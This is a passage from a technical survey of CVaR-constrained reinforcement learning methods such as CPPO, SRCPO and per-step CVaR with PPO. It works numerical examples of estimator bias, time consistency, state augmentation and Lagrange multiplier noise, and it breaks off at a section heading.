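These are the updates of Chow and colleagues, applied to reward instead of cost. The first gradient contains the factor λ, so η stops updating whenever λ is zero. This does little harm, because an out-of-date η makes the constraint look worse than it is. If the constraint then appears violated, λ rises and η starts updating again.

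In the second gradient, ∇log P(episode) is the score of the trajectory. The environment's probabilities don't depend on θ, so the score is the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over every step. The λ term is the tail penalty, which applies only to episodes with return below η.

To limit a cost instead, one replaces R with −C, η with −η and f with −d. The bracket then becomes the familiar η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε − d.

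### One update from 20 episodes

As an example of the cost version, suppose ε = 0.1, the limit is d = 50, and the current values are η = 30 and λ = 2. In a batch of 20 episodes, 17 cost less than 30 and the others cost 34, 48 and 80.

Three episodes in 20, or 15 per cent, have costs above η. That is more than ε = 0.1, so η is too low for this batch. The gradient with respect to η is 2 × (1 − 0.15/0.1) = −1, so a descent step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises η from 30 to 30.05.

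The excesses over η are 4, 18 and 50, which add up to 72. The average excess over all 20 episodes is 3.6, so the CVaR estimate is 30 + 3.6/0.1 = 66. The mean of the two worst episodes is 64, which any η between 34 and 48 would have given.

The estimate is 16 over the limit, so with the same learning rate λ rises by 0.8, from 2 to 2.8. This is 16 times as far as η moved. At 0.05 per update, η would take 80 similar batches to reach 34. But the convergence proof of Chow and colleagues needs η to settle fastest and λ slowest.

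Setting η too high causes different problems from setting it too low. At η = 100, no episode in the batch exceeds the threshold, so the CVaR estimate is 100 and the constraint appears badly violated. But every excess is zero, so the policy gets no tail penalty, and raising λ cannot help until η comes down. At η = 0, every episode with a positive cost counts as part of the tail, and the estimate is the mean cost divided by ε. CPPO then behaves as if it had a very strict limit on expected cost.

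### Two biases with opposite signs

If η is fixed before the batch arrives, the batch average of η + (C − η)⁺/ε is an unbiased estimate of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at that η. CVaR is the minimum of that expression over η, so any η that doesn't minimize it gives an estimate of CVaR that is too high on average.

Fitting η to the batch reverses the bias, making the CVaR estimate too low on average. The fitted η minimizes the estimate on that batch, so the result is never higher than the estimate using the true VaR, and that estimate is right on average.

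Exponential costs with mean 1 give a sense of the sizes. At ε = 0.05, the VaR is 3.00 and the CVaR is 4.00. For batches of 20 episodes:

| Threshold η | Average CVaR estimate |
|---|---|
| True VaR | 4.00 |
| 1 below the VaR | 4.71 |
| 1 above the VaR | 4.36 |
| Fitted to the batch | 3.60 |

In the last row, the estimate is the cost of the worst episode. CPPO avoids this bias if it computes all three gradients before updating η, because η then depends only on earlier batches. Its estimate tends to overstate CVaR, and more so when η updates slowly.

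That holds only on average, and single batches remain very noisy. Policy B, for example, costs 500 in 4 per cent of episodes. With η at the policy's VaR of 0, each of these episodes in a batch of 20 adds 500 to the estimate, which now averages the true 400 instead of 279. But the 44 per cent of batches with no such episode still give 0, and the 19 per cent with two or more give at least 1,000, twice the cost of the worst possible episode.

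### The penalty outside the clip

CPPO uses PPO's clipped objective for the reward part of the policy update but leaves the tail penalty unclipped. In the example above, with λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the three tail episodes get weights of 80, 360 and 1,000, and every action in an episode gets the same weight. If a robot walks well for 900 steps and then falls, the penalty discourages the 900 good steps as strongly as the bad one. The probabilities of the good steps recover over many batches, because those steps also occur in episodes that end well, but this takes a long time with only one to three tail episodes per batch.

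The pseudocode in the paper's appendix also weights the two parts differently from the Lagrangian. It averages the PPO term over episodes and time steps, but it averages the tail term over episodes only and sums it over steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, this makes the tail penalty about 1,000 times stronger relative to reward than λ suggests. (The PPO term also has the wrong sign as printed, so a literal implementation would make the reward worse. The gradient in the main text is correct.)

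The penalty on log P can move the policy arbitrarily far on a single batch, because a log-probability can fall without limit and the penalty, unlike PPO's main term, is not clipped. If an implementation applies the penalty in every PPO pass over the batch, it could make the actions in one bad episode almost impossible.

### A floor that moves with the policy

Ying and colleagues were after robustness more than safety limits. They wanted policies that keep working when the simulator's physics or the robot's sensors change. They prove that if the transition probabilities change, the mean return changes by at most

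2γ/(1 − γ) × (largest total variation distance) × (value range)

where the value range is the gap in expected return between the best and worst states. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, a total variation distance of 0.01 already allows a drop of about twice the entire range. A similar bound, with an extra term for the size of the rewards, covers errors in what the agent observes.

Ying and colleagues use CVaR as a proxy for the value of the worst state. They prove that the CVaR of the return is never above the CVaR of V(s) over starting states, so a lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. But this bound covers only the starting states and doesn't limit the value of the best state, so a policy can satisfy the constraint while its value range grows.

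The floor f isn't fixed either. After each epoch, CPPO resets it to the mean return of the worst K of the N episodes, with K/N larger than ε. Suppose ε = 0.1, N = 20 and K = 4, and the four worst returns are 100, 200, 300 and 400. The new floor is 250. If the next batch has the same returns, its worst tenth averages 150, so the policy violates the constraint by 100. If the policy gets worse and the four lowest returns fall to 0, 0, 100 and 100, the floor drops to 50.

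The constraint therefore requires the worst tenth of episodes to do better than the worst fifth did last time. A policy can meet it only while its tail is improving quickly. This steadily pushes the policy to improve its worst episodes, which may well be useful, but a user cannot require a particular CVaR. The constraint also makes λ keep rising for as long as the policy does not change.

If no episode can return more than M, the best constrained policy is guaranteed a mean return of at least (J* − (1 − ε)M)/ε, where J* is the unconstrained optimum and ε is the tail fraction. This bound is uninformative when ε is small. For example, it is −16,000 for J* = 3,000, M = 4,000 and ε = 0.05.

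### Mean reward on five MuJoCo tasks

Ying and colleagues trained CPPO on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten random seeds each. The table gives the mean return. The last column is the standard error of the difference, from the reported spread between seeds:

| Task | PPO | CPPO | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 | 3,515 | 142 | 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 | 3,681 | 435 | 464 |
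| Walker2d | 2,946 | 3,194 | 248 | 362 |
| Swimmer | 122 | 182 | 60 | 15 |
| Hopper | 2,726 | 3,145 | 419 | 285 |

CPPO scored highest on every task, but only on Swimmer was the difference much larger than the variation between seeds. An earlier CVaR-constrained policy gradient method from Chow and Ghavamzadeh, which does not use PPO, scored 7 on Ant and 1,039 on Hopper. Most of CPPO's gain over that method probably comes from PPO.

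Ying and colleagues also changed the robots' mass and added noise to their observations, both random noise and noise chosen to do the most damage. CPPO held up best on Swimmer and Hopper. All of these tests measure average return. The paper gives neither the tail fraction nor K, and it doesn't report the CVaR of any trained policy. The experiments are reasonable evidence that penalizing poor episodes does not hurt the mean and may help it, but they don't show whether CPPO can keep the CVaR at a chosen level.

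### Clipping the tail term on a walking robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, modified CPPO to train a four-legged robot. They kept the constraint on the lower tail of reward and the updates for η and λ, with a cap on λ. Their main changes were to the policy update.

Their tail penalty uses PPO's probability ratio ρ in place of the log-probability. Let x be an episode's shortfall below η and w′ a clip width. Each time step then adds λ/ε times

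min( ρx, (1 + w′)x )

to a loss that the algorithm minimizes. The ratio cannot fall below zero, so the most an update can gain from making a bad action rarer is finite.

The clip as printed is backwards. PPO takes a minimum because it maximizes its objective, so a penalty to be minimized needs a maximum. With w′ = 0.2, if an action from a bad episode has already become half as likely, the penalty still pushes its probability down at full strength. If the action has become 1.5 times as likely, the penalty has no gradient, although PPO's own clip is designed to keep the gradient in that case. The released results may come from code that differs from the formula.

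Zeng and Dixit also avoid waiting for episodes to finish. They run 2,048 simulated robots in parallel, cut each trajectory after T steps, and add the value network's prediction for the rest:

R̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1} + γᵀV(s_T)

This saves a lot of simulation, but V predicts a mean, so R̃ leaves out any randomness after step T. If the remaining return is 0 or 100 with equal probability, V is 50 and R̃ is the same in both cases. The tail of R̃ is therefore milder than the tail of R, for the same reason that the CVaR of V(s) is milder than the CVaR of the return in Ying and colleagues' proof.

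The floor still moves because it is a running average, with weight 0.3 on the VaR of the latest batch and 0.7 on the old floor. For returns, VaR is never below CVaR, so the constraint stays violated by design unless the tail improves. Zeng and Dixit offer no new theorem. They rely on the robustness bounds of Ying and colleagues and on the convergence result of Chow and colleagues, which covers the plain gradient updates but not the clipped loss.

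In training runs with ten seeds at ε = 0.25, the modified algorithm started more slowly than PPO and ended at about the same mean return. CPPO was unstable and slower. It lacks both the clipped ratio and the predicted returns, so the absence of either could be responsible.

Zeng and Dixit trained policies on flat ground with plain PPO and at five tail fractions (ε), then tested them in eight altered simulations. With drifting velocity readings or delayed commands, the policy with ε = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR. Under changed friction or stale sensor data, ε = 0.25 did best, while plain PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor gains. So a smaller tail fraction did not always make the robot more robust.

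They then ran three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, with 15 trials per policy on each surface. The grass was artificial turf with soft cones hidden under it:

| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| ε = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

(Most of these percentages don't match a whole number of trials out of 15, so they are presumably rounded.) The most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb the ramp in about 30 per cent of attempts.

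Since no tail fraction is best everywhere, the robot selects one as it walks. It uses a bandit algorithm, which tries each option and shifts towards those that produce the most reward. Within about two minutes, the algorithm settled on PPO for flat ground and ε = 0.25 for the ramp. On grass it split its choices between ε = 0.25 and PPO and dropped ε = 0.05, the policy that stayed upright most often, because selection is based only on reward and that policy received the least. Zeng and Dixit list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for anyone who wants the CVaR constraint for safety.

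### Rewriting the reward and leaving PPO alone

The trouble with CPPO's penalty is that it attaches to whole episodes, while PPO is built around individual steps. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, remove the mismatch by changing the target. They apply CVaR to the cost of single time steps, and the penalty then fits inside the reward:

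r′ = r + λ( d − η − (c − η)⁺/ε )

Here c is the cost of the step and d is a limit per step. If the cost is speed, with d = 2, η = 1.5, ε = 0.3 and λ = 1, then a step at speed 1.4 gets a bonus of 0.5 and a step at 1.8 gets a penalty of 0.5.

PPO needs no changes. It trains on r′ with its usual clip and advantage estimates while η and λ stay fixed. The algorithm then collects fresh trajectories with the new policy and takes one gradient step on η and one on λ. The same scheme works for other optimized certainty equivalents, which are risk measures that, like CVaR, are defined by optimizing over a threshold.

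Lee and colleagues prove more about this scheme than exists for CPPO:

- For a fixed η, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, provided some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- If Slater's condition also holds for every η in a region around the best value, the result extends to the search over η within that region. Using a neural network adds an error that depends on how well it can approximate any policy.
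- The updates of η and λ approach a stationary point, provided PPO returns a nearly optimal policy every time and the problem is smooth enough.

A stationary point may not be the best η, and reaching one may take a very long time. With noisy gradients, the number of iterations in the theorem grows like 1/e⁸ for a tolerance e, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of iterations by 256. In the experiments, PPO seems to have made one ordinary update per iteration, which is well short of solving the problem each time.

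Lee and colleagues tested four navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with ε = 0.3. These are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes:

| Task | PPO cost | New cost | PPO reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 151 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 207 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The agent reached zero cost on all four tasks, though on Button it gave up nearly 90 per cent of its reward to do so. These results don't test CVaR, because the limit was d = 0 and costs were 0 or 1. The CVaR of a nonnegative cost can be 0 only if the cost is always 0, so every tail fraction gives the same constraint, as does a limit of 0 on the mean. No policy can have a cost strictly below 0, so Slater's condition fails and the duality results don't apply here. Each episode also began from the same state, which leaves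 out much of the variety that produces rare failures.

Lee and colleagues tested the threshold properly in the speed-limit tasks, where they trained four simulated robots to move fast without exceeding half of PPO's top speed. After training, η matched the corresponding quantile of the robot's speed over 100 new episodes, as expected from the theory. This took careful tuning. They tried step sizes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, settled on 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both η and λ, and chose starting values from which η could reach the speed limit during training. For HalfCheetah, η started at 1.3 with a limit of 3.2. Runs took 5 to 18 million steps across the experiments. They don't report how many seeds they used.

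### A separate search for the threshold

Even with perfect gradients, updating η and the policy together can get stuck. Suppose the limit is 25 at ε = 0.05. A slow policy costs 20 in every episode. A fast policy, which earns more reward, costs 40 in 3 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression gives:

| | η = 20 | η = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow policy | 20 | 400 |
| Fast policy | 32 | 24 |

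The true CVaRs are 20 and 24, so both policies are acceptable and the fast one is better. But an algorithm that has learned the slow policy has η = 20, and at that threshold the fast policy appears to break the limit. If the agent drifts towards the fast policy, the penalty may push it back before η can fall.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) deals with this by searching over η separately. Its algorithm, spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), solves an inner problem to find the best policy for each fixed η, and an outer problem to find the η whose policy earns the most reward within the limit. In the example, the inner solution is the slow policy at η = 20 and the fast one at η = 0, and the outer solution is η = 0.

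Training a separate network for every η would take far too much computation. SRCPO instead trains one policy network that takes η as an input, and draws a value of η for each episode from a learned distribution. The distribution shifts towards values whose policies score well on mean reward minus a multiple of any constraint violation. SRCPO uses a trust-region policy update instead of PPO's clipped objective. Like CVaR-CPO, it estimates the expected excess over η from quantile critics and the cost so far.

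The method also covers spectral risk measures, which average the cost quantiles with weights that rise towards the worst outcomes. CVaR gives zero weight outside the tail and equal weight within it, so it needs only one threshold. Smoother weightings need several thresholds. With M weight levels, the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/M.

Kim and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum, where Chow and colleagues could show only a local one. The conditions are strict:

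- The states (including the cost so far), actions and candidate values of η must all be finite in number.
- The policy must store a separate parameter for every state and action, and its gradients must be exact.
- Some policy must satisfy the constraints with room to spare, and the step sizes must shrink on a schedule.

The inner problem also has a convergence rate. After T updates, the average loss of reward and the average violation are at most a constant divided by (1 − γ)^2.5 √T, where the constant is at least 20. At γ = 0.99, the bound doesn't fall to 1 until at least four trillion updates. Practical runs are far shorter, so the theorem supports the design but guarantees little about any policy it produces.

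The tested version of SRCPO departs further from the theory. It uses neural networks and, for a fair comparison with competing methods, omits the episode's accumulated cost from the networks' inputs. Without that information, the policy can't distinguish an episode that has nearly reached its threshold from one that has incurred no cost.

The experiments covered four Safety Gymnasium tasks and two walking robots, each with ε = 0.25 and five seeds. On every task, SRCPO had the highest reward among the algorithms whose average cost per step stayed below the threshold, which was 0.025 for all but one of the cost types. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to the optimality guarantee, but the tested algorithm doesn't satisfy the guarantee's conditions, and its critics and update rule also differ from the competitors'. An average cost below the threshold doesn't show that the worst quarter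 of episodes met it.

They examined the tail of the cost distribution directly on one task, in which a point robot moves to a goal. Over 500 episodes per trained policy, a smaller tail fraction made high costs rarer, as expected, but also reduced reward. Training on this task took 9 hours 52 minutes with SRCPO and 6 hours 17 minutes with their version of CPPO, which used the learning rate of 0.05 for both η and λ.

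## Whole-episode CVaR and per-step CVaR

CPPO constrains the average over the worst episodes, while the algorithm of Lee and colleagues constrains the average over the worst time steps. A third option, nested CVaR, applies the tail average again at every step. With the same tail fraction ε and limit d, the three constraints can differ greatly.

### Three definitions

Static CVaR is the familiar average over the worst fraction ε of whole episodes.

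Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the episode. In each state, it is the CVaR of the current cost plus the nested CVaR of the next state:

N(s) = CVaR[ c + γN(s′) ]

Per-step CVaR pools the time steps from all episodes and averages the cost of the worst fraction ε of them.

Suppose an episode has two steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability 0.1. There is no discounting, and ε = 0.1.

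- Static: the total is 2 in 1 per cent of episodes and 1 in 18 per cent. The worst tenth is the 1 per cent at 2 and another 9 per cent at 1, so the static CVaR is 1.1.
- Nested: at the second step, the worst tenth of outcomes all cost 1. Seen from the first step, the total is therefore 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, so the nested CVaR is 2.
- Per-step: one step in ten costs 1, so the per-step CVaR is 1.

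The gap widens in longer episodes:

| Episode | Static | Nested | Per-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, chance 0.1 each, ε = 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 steps, chance 0.1 each, ε = 0.1 | 2.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 steps, chance 0.001 each, ε = 0.05 | 3.5 | 20 | 0.02 |

In the two-step case, the nested CVaR of 2 is the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, although ε is 10 per cent. In the ten-step case, only one episode in ten billion costs as much as the nested CVaR. This policy would violate a limit of 5 on the nested CVaR, even though only about one episode in 7,000 costs more than 5.

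In the last row, each step adds 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 to the nested CVaR, so the nested CVaR equals the mean cost divided by ε. A nested limit of 20 is then the same as a limit of 1 on the mean cost.

### Time consistency

A risk measure is time-consistent if the plan that looks best under it at the start still looks best later. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which CVaR is not time-consistent. In the example, CVaR is the mean of the lowest tenth of rewards, so higher is better.

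An agent receives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise arrives in state B. There it can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, with ε = 0.1, a plan to gamble has a CVaR of (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 0.7 and a plan to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches B and recalculates CVaR with the same ε, the gamble's CVaR is −2 and the certain reward's is still 0, so it abandons its plan.

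One solution is to keep judging risk from the start of the episode. The agent reaches B in only a tenth of episodes, so everything that can happen there already belongs to the worst tenth. At B it should therefore compare means, which amounts to raising ε from 0.1 to 1. The gamble has a mean of 0.7, so the agent keeps its plan to take it. Gagne and Dayan call this precommitted CVaR, and it is what a static constraint requires. The other solution is nested CVaR, which scores the gamble at −2 from the beginning, so the agent never plans to take it.

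Both solutions can produce behaviour a designer might not want. Gagne and Dayan compared them in a small grid where reaching the goal on the right gains 3 points, quitting on the left loses 2, and falling into lava at the bottom loses 15. Moves sometimes slip downwards, twice as often when the agent heads right. At ε = 0.18, the static agent headed for the goal from every square, even beside the lava. It would have quit if it had started beside the lava, so its behaviour in the same square depends on where the episode began. An agent that recalculated CVaR in every state set off for the goal but turned back after slipping. The nested agent quit immediately.

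Nested CVaR can also give great weight to unlikely events. In an extended version of the first example, a loss of 5 has a probability of one in ten thousand from the start. With ε = 0.1, the nested agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid it.

### Why the original state is not enough

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state in terms of the values of its possible next states. Unlike mean cost, static CVaR has no such equation, and neither do quantiles.

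To see why, suppose that state s leads to X or Y with equal probability, and that Y never costs anything. If X costs 10 with probability 0.1, its CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 10. The total cost from s is then 10 with probability 0.05, so the CVaR at s is 5. If X instead costs 10 every time, its CVaR is still 10, but the CVaR at s is now 10. The CVaRs of X and Y are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the CVaR at s.

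A distributional cost critic can estimate whole-episode CVaR for a fixed policy, because the distribution of total cost satisfies a Bellman equation even though its CVaR does not. Improving the policy is harder, because the best action can depend on costs the agent has already incurred.

Suppose the first step costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the agent then always arrives in the same state. There it can go slowly, which costs nothing and earns nothing, or quickly, which costs 5 and earns a reward of 1. The limit is d = 10 at ε = 0.1:

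| Policy | Static CVaR | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 10 | 0 |
| Always fast | 15 | 1 |
| Fast only if the first step cost nothing | 10 | 0.9 |

The last policy is the best one within the limit, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first cost. Without that memory, going fast with any probability p gives a CVaR of 10 + 5p, so the agent must always go slowly and earns nothing.

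### Adding the cost so far to the state

The standard solution is to fix the threshold η and add the accumulated cost to the state, as the actor-critic algorithms of Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues do. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces this technique back to at least 1977.

With discounting, the agent would seem to need η, the discounted cost so far and the current discount. As *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains, one number is enough. For costs, it is the remaining budget b, which starts at η and changes after each step:

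b ← (b − c)/γ

Let W(s, b) be the expected amount by which the discounted cost from s onward exceeds b. Then

W(s, b) = γ E[ W(s′, (b − c)/γ) ]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, with b as part of the state. The static CVaR is the minimum over η of η + E[W(s₀, η)]/ε, where s₀ is the starting state.

In the slow-or-fast example, η = 10. If the first step cost 10, then b = 0, and going fast adds an excess of 5. If the first step cost nothing, then b = 10, and going fast adds no excess. The algorithm can therefore learn to choose differently in the two cases.

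The equation also shows how the penalty under a static constraint depends on the agent's luck so far. While the remaining budget can cover any further cost, additional costs carry no penalty. Once the budget is gone, every additional unit of cost adds the same penalty, so the agent minimizes mean cost from then on. This corresponds to the rise in ε from 0.1 to 1 in Gagne and Dayan's example.

The extra variable doesn't determine η, so the algorithm still has to search for it or learn it. *Beyond CVaR* covers a wider class of risk measures that need several thresholds, and its method avoids a full search over them because that would take too much computation. Tabular methods also have to discretize b, which has no natural upper or lower bound. A neural network can take b as one more input, but its training data includes few states in which the budget is nearly gone.

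Distributional methods need the extra variable too, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls "stock". The right variable depends on what the constraint measures. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) adds the running maximum instead of the running total to limit the CVaR of the largest single cost in an episode.

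Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to two off-policy algorithms. The constraint that they call CVaR is a limit on the expected excess over d:

E[(C − d)⁺] ≤ B

This constraint has no tail fraction. Setting η = d in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that it implies CVaR ≤ d + B/ε. With B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the CVaR could be as much as 20 above d.

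### Adding the tail fraction instead

Another approach adds the current tail fraction to the state. This is attractive because a tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid. Leaving out the immediate cost, the CVaR at s is the largest possible value of

Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × (CVaR from s′ at tail fraction ε·ξ(s′))

The weights ξ average to 1, and none exceeds 1/ε. They describe how the worst episodes are divided among the next states. In Gagne and Dayan's example, state B has a weight of 10, which raises the tail fraction there from 0.1 to 1.

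In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm for finding the best policy, and many later papers built on it. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but that the algorithm can fail to find the best policy no matter how fine the grid is.

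In a small example of the problem, half of all episodes start in state Y, where the cost is always 2. The other half start in X, where the agent chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At ε = 0.5, the certain cost gives a static CVaR of 3 and the gamble gives 3.6, so the best achievable value is 3, but the algorithm returns 2.67. Under a limit of 2.8, it would wrongly report that the agent can meet the constraint, when no policy can.

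The algorithm goes wrong because it chooses the best action separately for every possible set of weights. At X, the certain cost is better if the tail fraction is below two thirds, and the gamble is better if it is above. But the weights depend on which action the agent takes, so a policy has to commit to an action before the worst episodes can be identified.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies whose calculated value is better than their true CVaR. They also give a problem in which no single policy is best for every initial tail fraction, even if it takes the current tail fraction as an input. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. Hau and colleagues note that their own result doesn't affect methods that add the accumulated cost or reward to the state.

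### Averaging CVaR over starting states

Episodes often start from different states, and averaging the CVaR that a critic predicts from each one can give a different result from the static CVaR over all episodes. Suppose 10 per cent of episodes start in states that always lead to a cost of 10, and the rest have no cost. The CVaR is 10 from the costly states and 0 from the others, so the average is 1. But at ε = 0.1, the static CVaR is 10, because the worst tenth of episodes all have a cost of 10.

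The average can never be higher than the static CVaR. For any threshold η,

η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε = E over s₀ of { η + E[(C − η)⁺ | s₀]/ε } ≥ E over s₀ of { CVaR from s₀ }

because each state's CVaR is the minimum of its own expression. Choosing the η that minimizes the left-hand side turns it into the static CVaR.

The static value uses one threshold for all episodes, while the average uses a separate threshold for each starting state. If costs are never negative, the average can underestimate the static value by a factor of up to 1/ε, and the example reaches that maximum.

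SDPO constrains this average. Zhang and Weng argue that this is conservative because the average is at least as high as "the CVaR of the mean", which averages the costs from different starting states before taking the CVaR. That is a weak test, because averaging the costs first lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones.

Limiting the CVaR from every starting state separately is stricter, but it still doesn't guarantee the static limit. Suppose half the starting states always cost 1, and the other half cost 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR from every state is 1, but the static CVaR is 1.45. The worst tenth of all episodes includes every episode that costs 10, and the rest of that tenth cost 1, whereas they would cost 0 if only the second half of the starting states were counted. The separate limits do guarantee that at most a fraction ε of all episodes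 exceed the limit, because the probability of exceeding it is at most ε from each starting state, and so is the average of those probabilities.

The nested CVaR in this example is also 1, even if the random starting state counts as a first step. So nested CVaR is often much stricter than static CVaR, but static CVaR can exceed it.

### The case for each definition

Static CVaR is easy to interpret for anyone who has to approve a system, and a tester can check it by running the policy. Its drawbacks are that the best policy may need to remember past costs and may take risks late in an episode that it would avoid at the start.

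Nested CVaR is easier to optimize because it has a Bellman equation in the original state, and a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal at later steps. But its value doesn't correspond to any stated percentile of episodes. Nested and static CVaR are equal if only one step is random, but with ten random steps the nested value can describe one episode in ten billion. The same ε can therefore mean different things for two policies on the same task.

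Deep reinforcement learning methods for nested risk come mostly from finance. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2021) developed policy-gradient and actor-critic methods for a broad class of nested measures, and tested them on trading, hedging and steering a robot around obstacles. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains two critic networks for nested CVaR, using a score whose average is lowest when the networks give the correct VaR and CVaR. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) uses one network for the VaR and another for the amount by which CVaR exceeds it, with a separate pair for each time step. That is practical for a hedge with a limited number of trading dates, but less so for a robot that makes 1,000 decisions per episode. These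 methods minimize nested risk instead of keeping it below a limit, so they aren't direct replacements for TRC or CPPO.

Per-step CVaR suits costs that matter at each moment, such as speed or the force on a joint. It needs no memory, and PPO can optimize it by changing the reward. Its weakness is that it ignores how costs are grouped into episodes. Consider two policies with 100-step episodes:

| Policy | Per-step CVaR, ε = 0.05 | Static CVaR, ε = 0.05 |
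|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 at one step of every episode | 0.2 | 1 |
| Costs 1 at every step of one episode in 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

A per-step limit gives some protection for whole episodes. The CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs, and by the shared-threshold argument, the average CVaR of the separate time steps is never more than the CVaR of all steps pooled. The static CVaR is therefore at most the number of steps times the per-step CVaR. In the table, this bound is 20, which equals the second policy's static CVaR but is 20 times the first policy's.

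If each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, a per-step CVaR limit below 1 is equivalent to a limit on the mean cost. The mean cost is the fraction p of steps that have a cost of 1. When p is less than ε, the per-step CVaR is p/ε, so limiting it to d is the same as limiting p to εd.

### What the algorithms constrain

The papers' equations define the constraints as follows:

| Algorithm | Source | Quantity limited | Taken over |
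|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | Kim and Oh | CVaR of discounted cost (Gaussian formula) | Whole episode |
| Canary | Tangri and Calliess | Probability that discounted cost exceeds d | Whole episode |
| CPPO | Ying and colleagues | Lower-tail CVaR of discounted reward | Whole episode |
| SRCPO | Kim and colleagues | Spectral risk of discounted cost, including CVaR | Whole episode |
| SDPO | Zhang and Weng | CVaR of discounted reward or cost | Each starting state, then averaged |
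| PPO with a modified reward | Lee and colleagues | CVaR of a single step's cost or reward | Time steps, with less weight on later ones |

CVaR-CPO also constrains the cost of whole episodes and, like Canary, includes the cost so far in the state. TRC, CPPO and the tested version of SRCPO don't include the cost so far, so they could not learn the policy that earns 0.9 in the slow-or-fast example.

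Even the whole-episode constraints usually don't limit the total cost a user would measure, because they discount later costs. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the discounted total. A policy that incurs this cost by wrecking the robot halfway through every 1,000-step episode could therefore satisfy a limit of 1 on the CVaR of discounted cost. Canary avoids this in its main experiments by setting the cost discount to 1.

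Lee and colleagues also give late steps less weight, but they point out that a small ε makes their measure more sensitive to rare, late events than a discounted total is. If the cost of 100 at step 500 is the only cost in every episode, the per-step CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 0.13. Multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) = 100 puts it on the discounted total's scale and gives 13, which is 20 times the whole-episode value of 0.66.

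## How the Lagrange multiplier responds to noisy tail estimates

Many CVaR-constrained PPO methods enforce their cost limit through a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how strongly each policy update penalizes cost. Dual ascent adjusts λ using a CVaR estimate that depends on only a few high-cost episodes. Because each adjustment starts from the previous λ, an error in one batch's estimate can affect many later updates.

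### From the batch to the policy

Scaling the earlier exponential costs up to a mean of 10 gives a VaR of 30 and a CVaR of 40 at ε = 0.05. With η at the true VaR, the CVaR estimate from 20 episodes has a standard deviation of 14, compared with about 2 for the mean cost of the same batch.

Noise of this size often puts the estimate on the wrong side of the limit. If the limit is 45, the policy meets it with 5 to spare, but about a quarter of batches show a violation. Just over half of batches show no violation when the limit is 35, even though the policy exceeds it by 5.

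With a learning rate of 0.05, an error of 14 moves λ by 0.7. CPPO weights each unit of excess cost by λ/ε, so this weight changes by 14. The excesses come from the one or two tail episodes in the next batch, so the noisy λ multiplies a gradient that is also noisy.

A large λ can also move the policy parameters too far in one update. To prevent this, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. The reward gradient then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient λ/(1 + λ). If λ rises from 1 to 9, the reward weight drops from a half to a tenth, so noise in λ also disrupts task learning.

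### How the error grows as the tail shrinks

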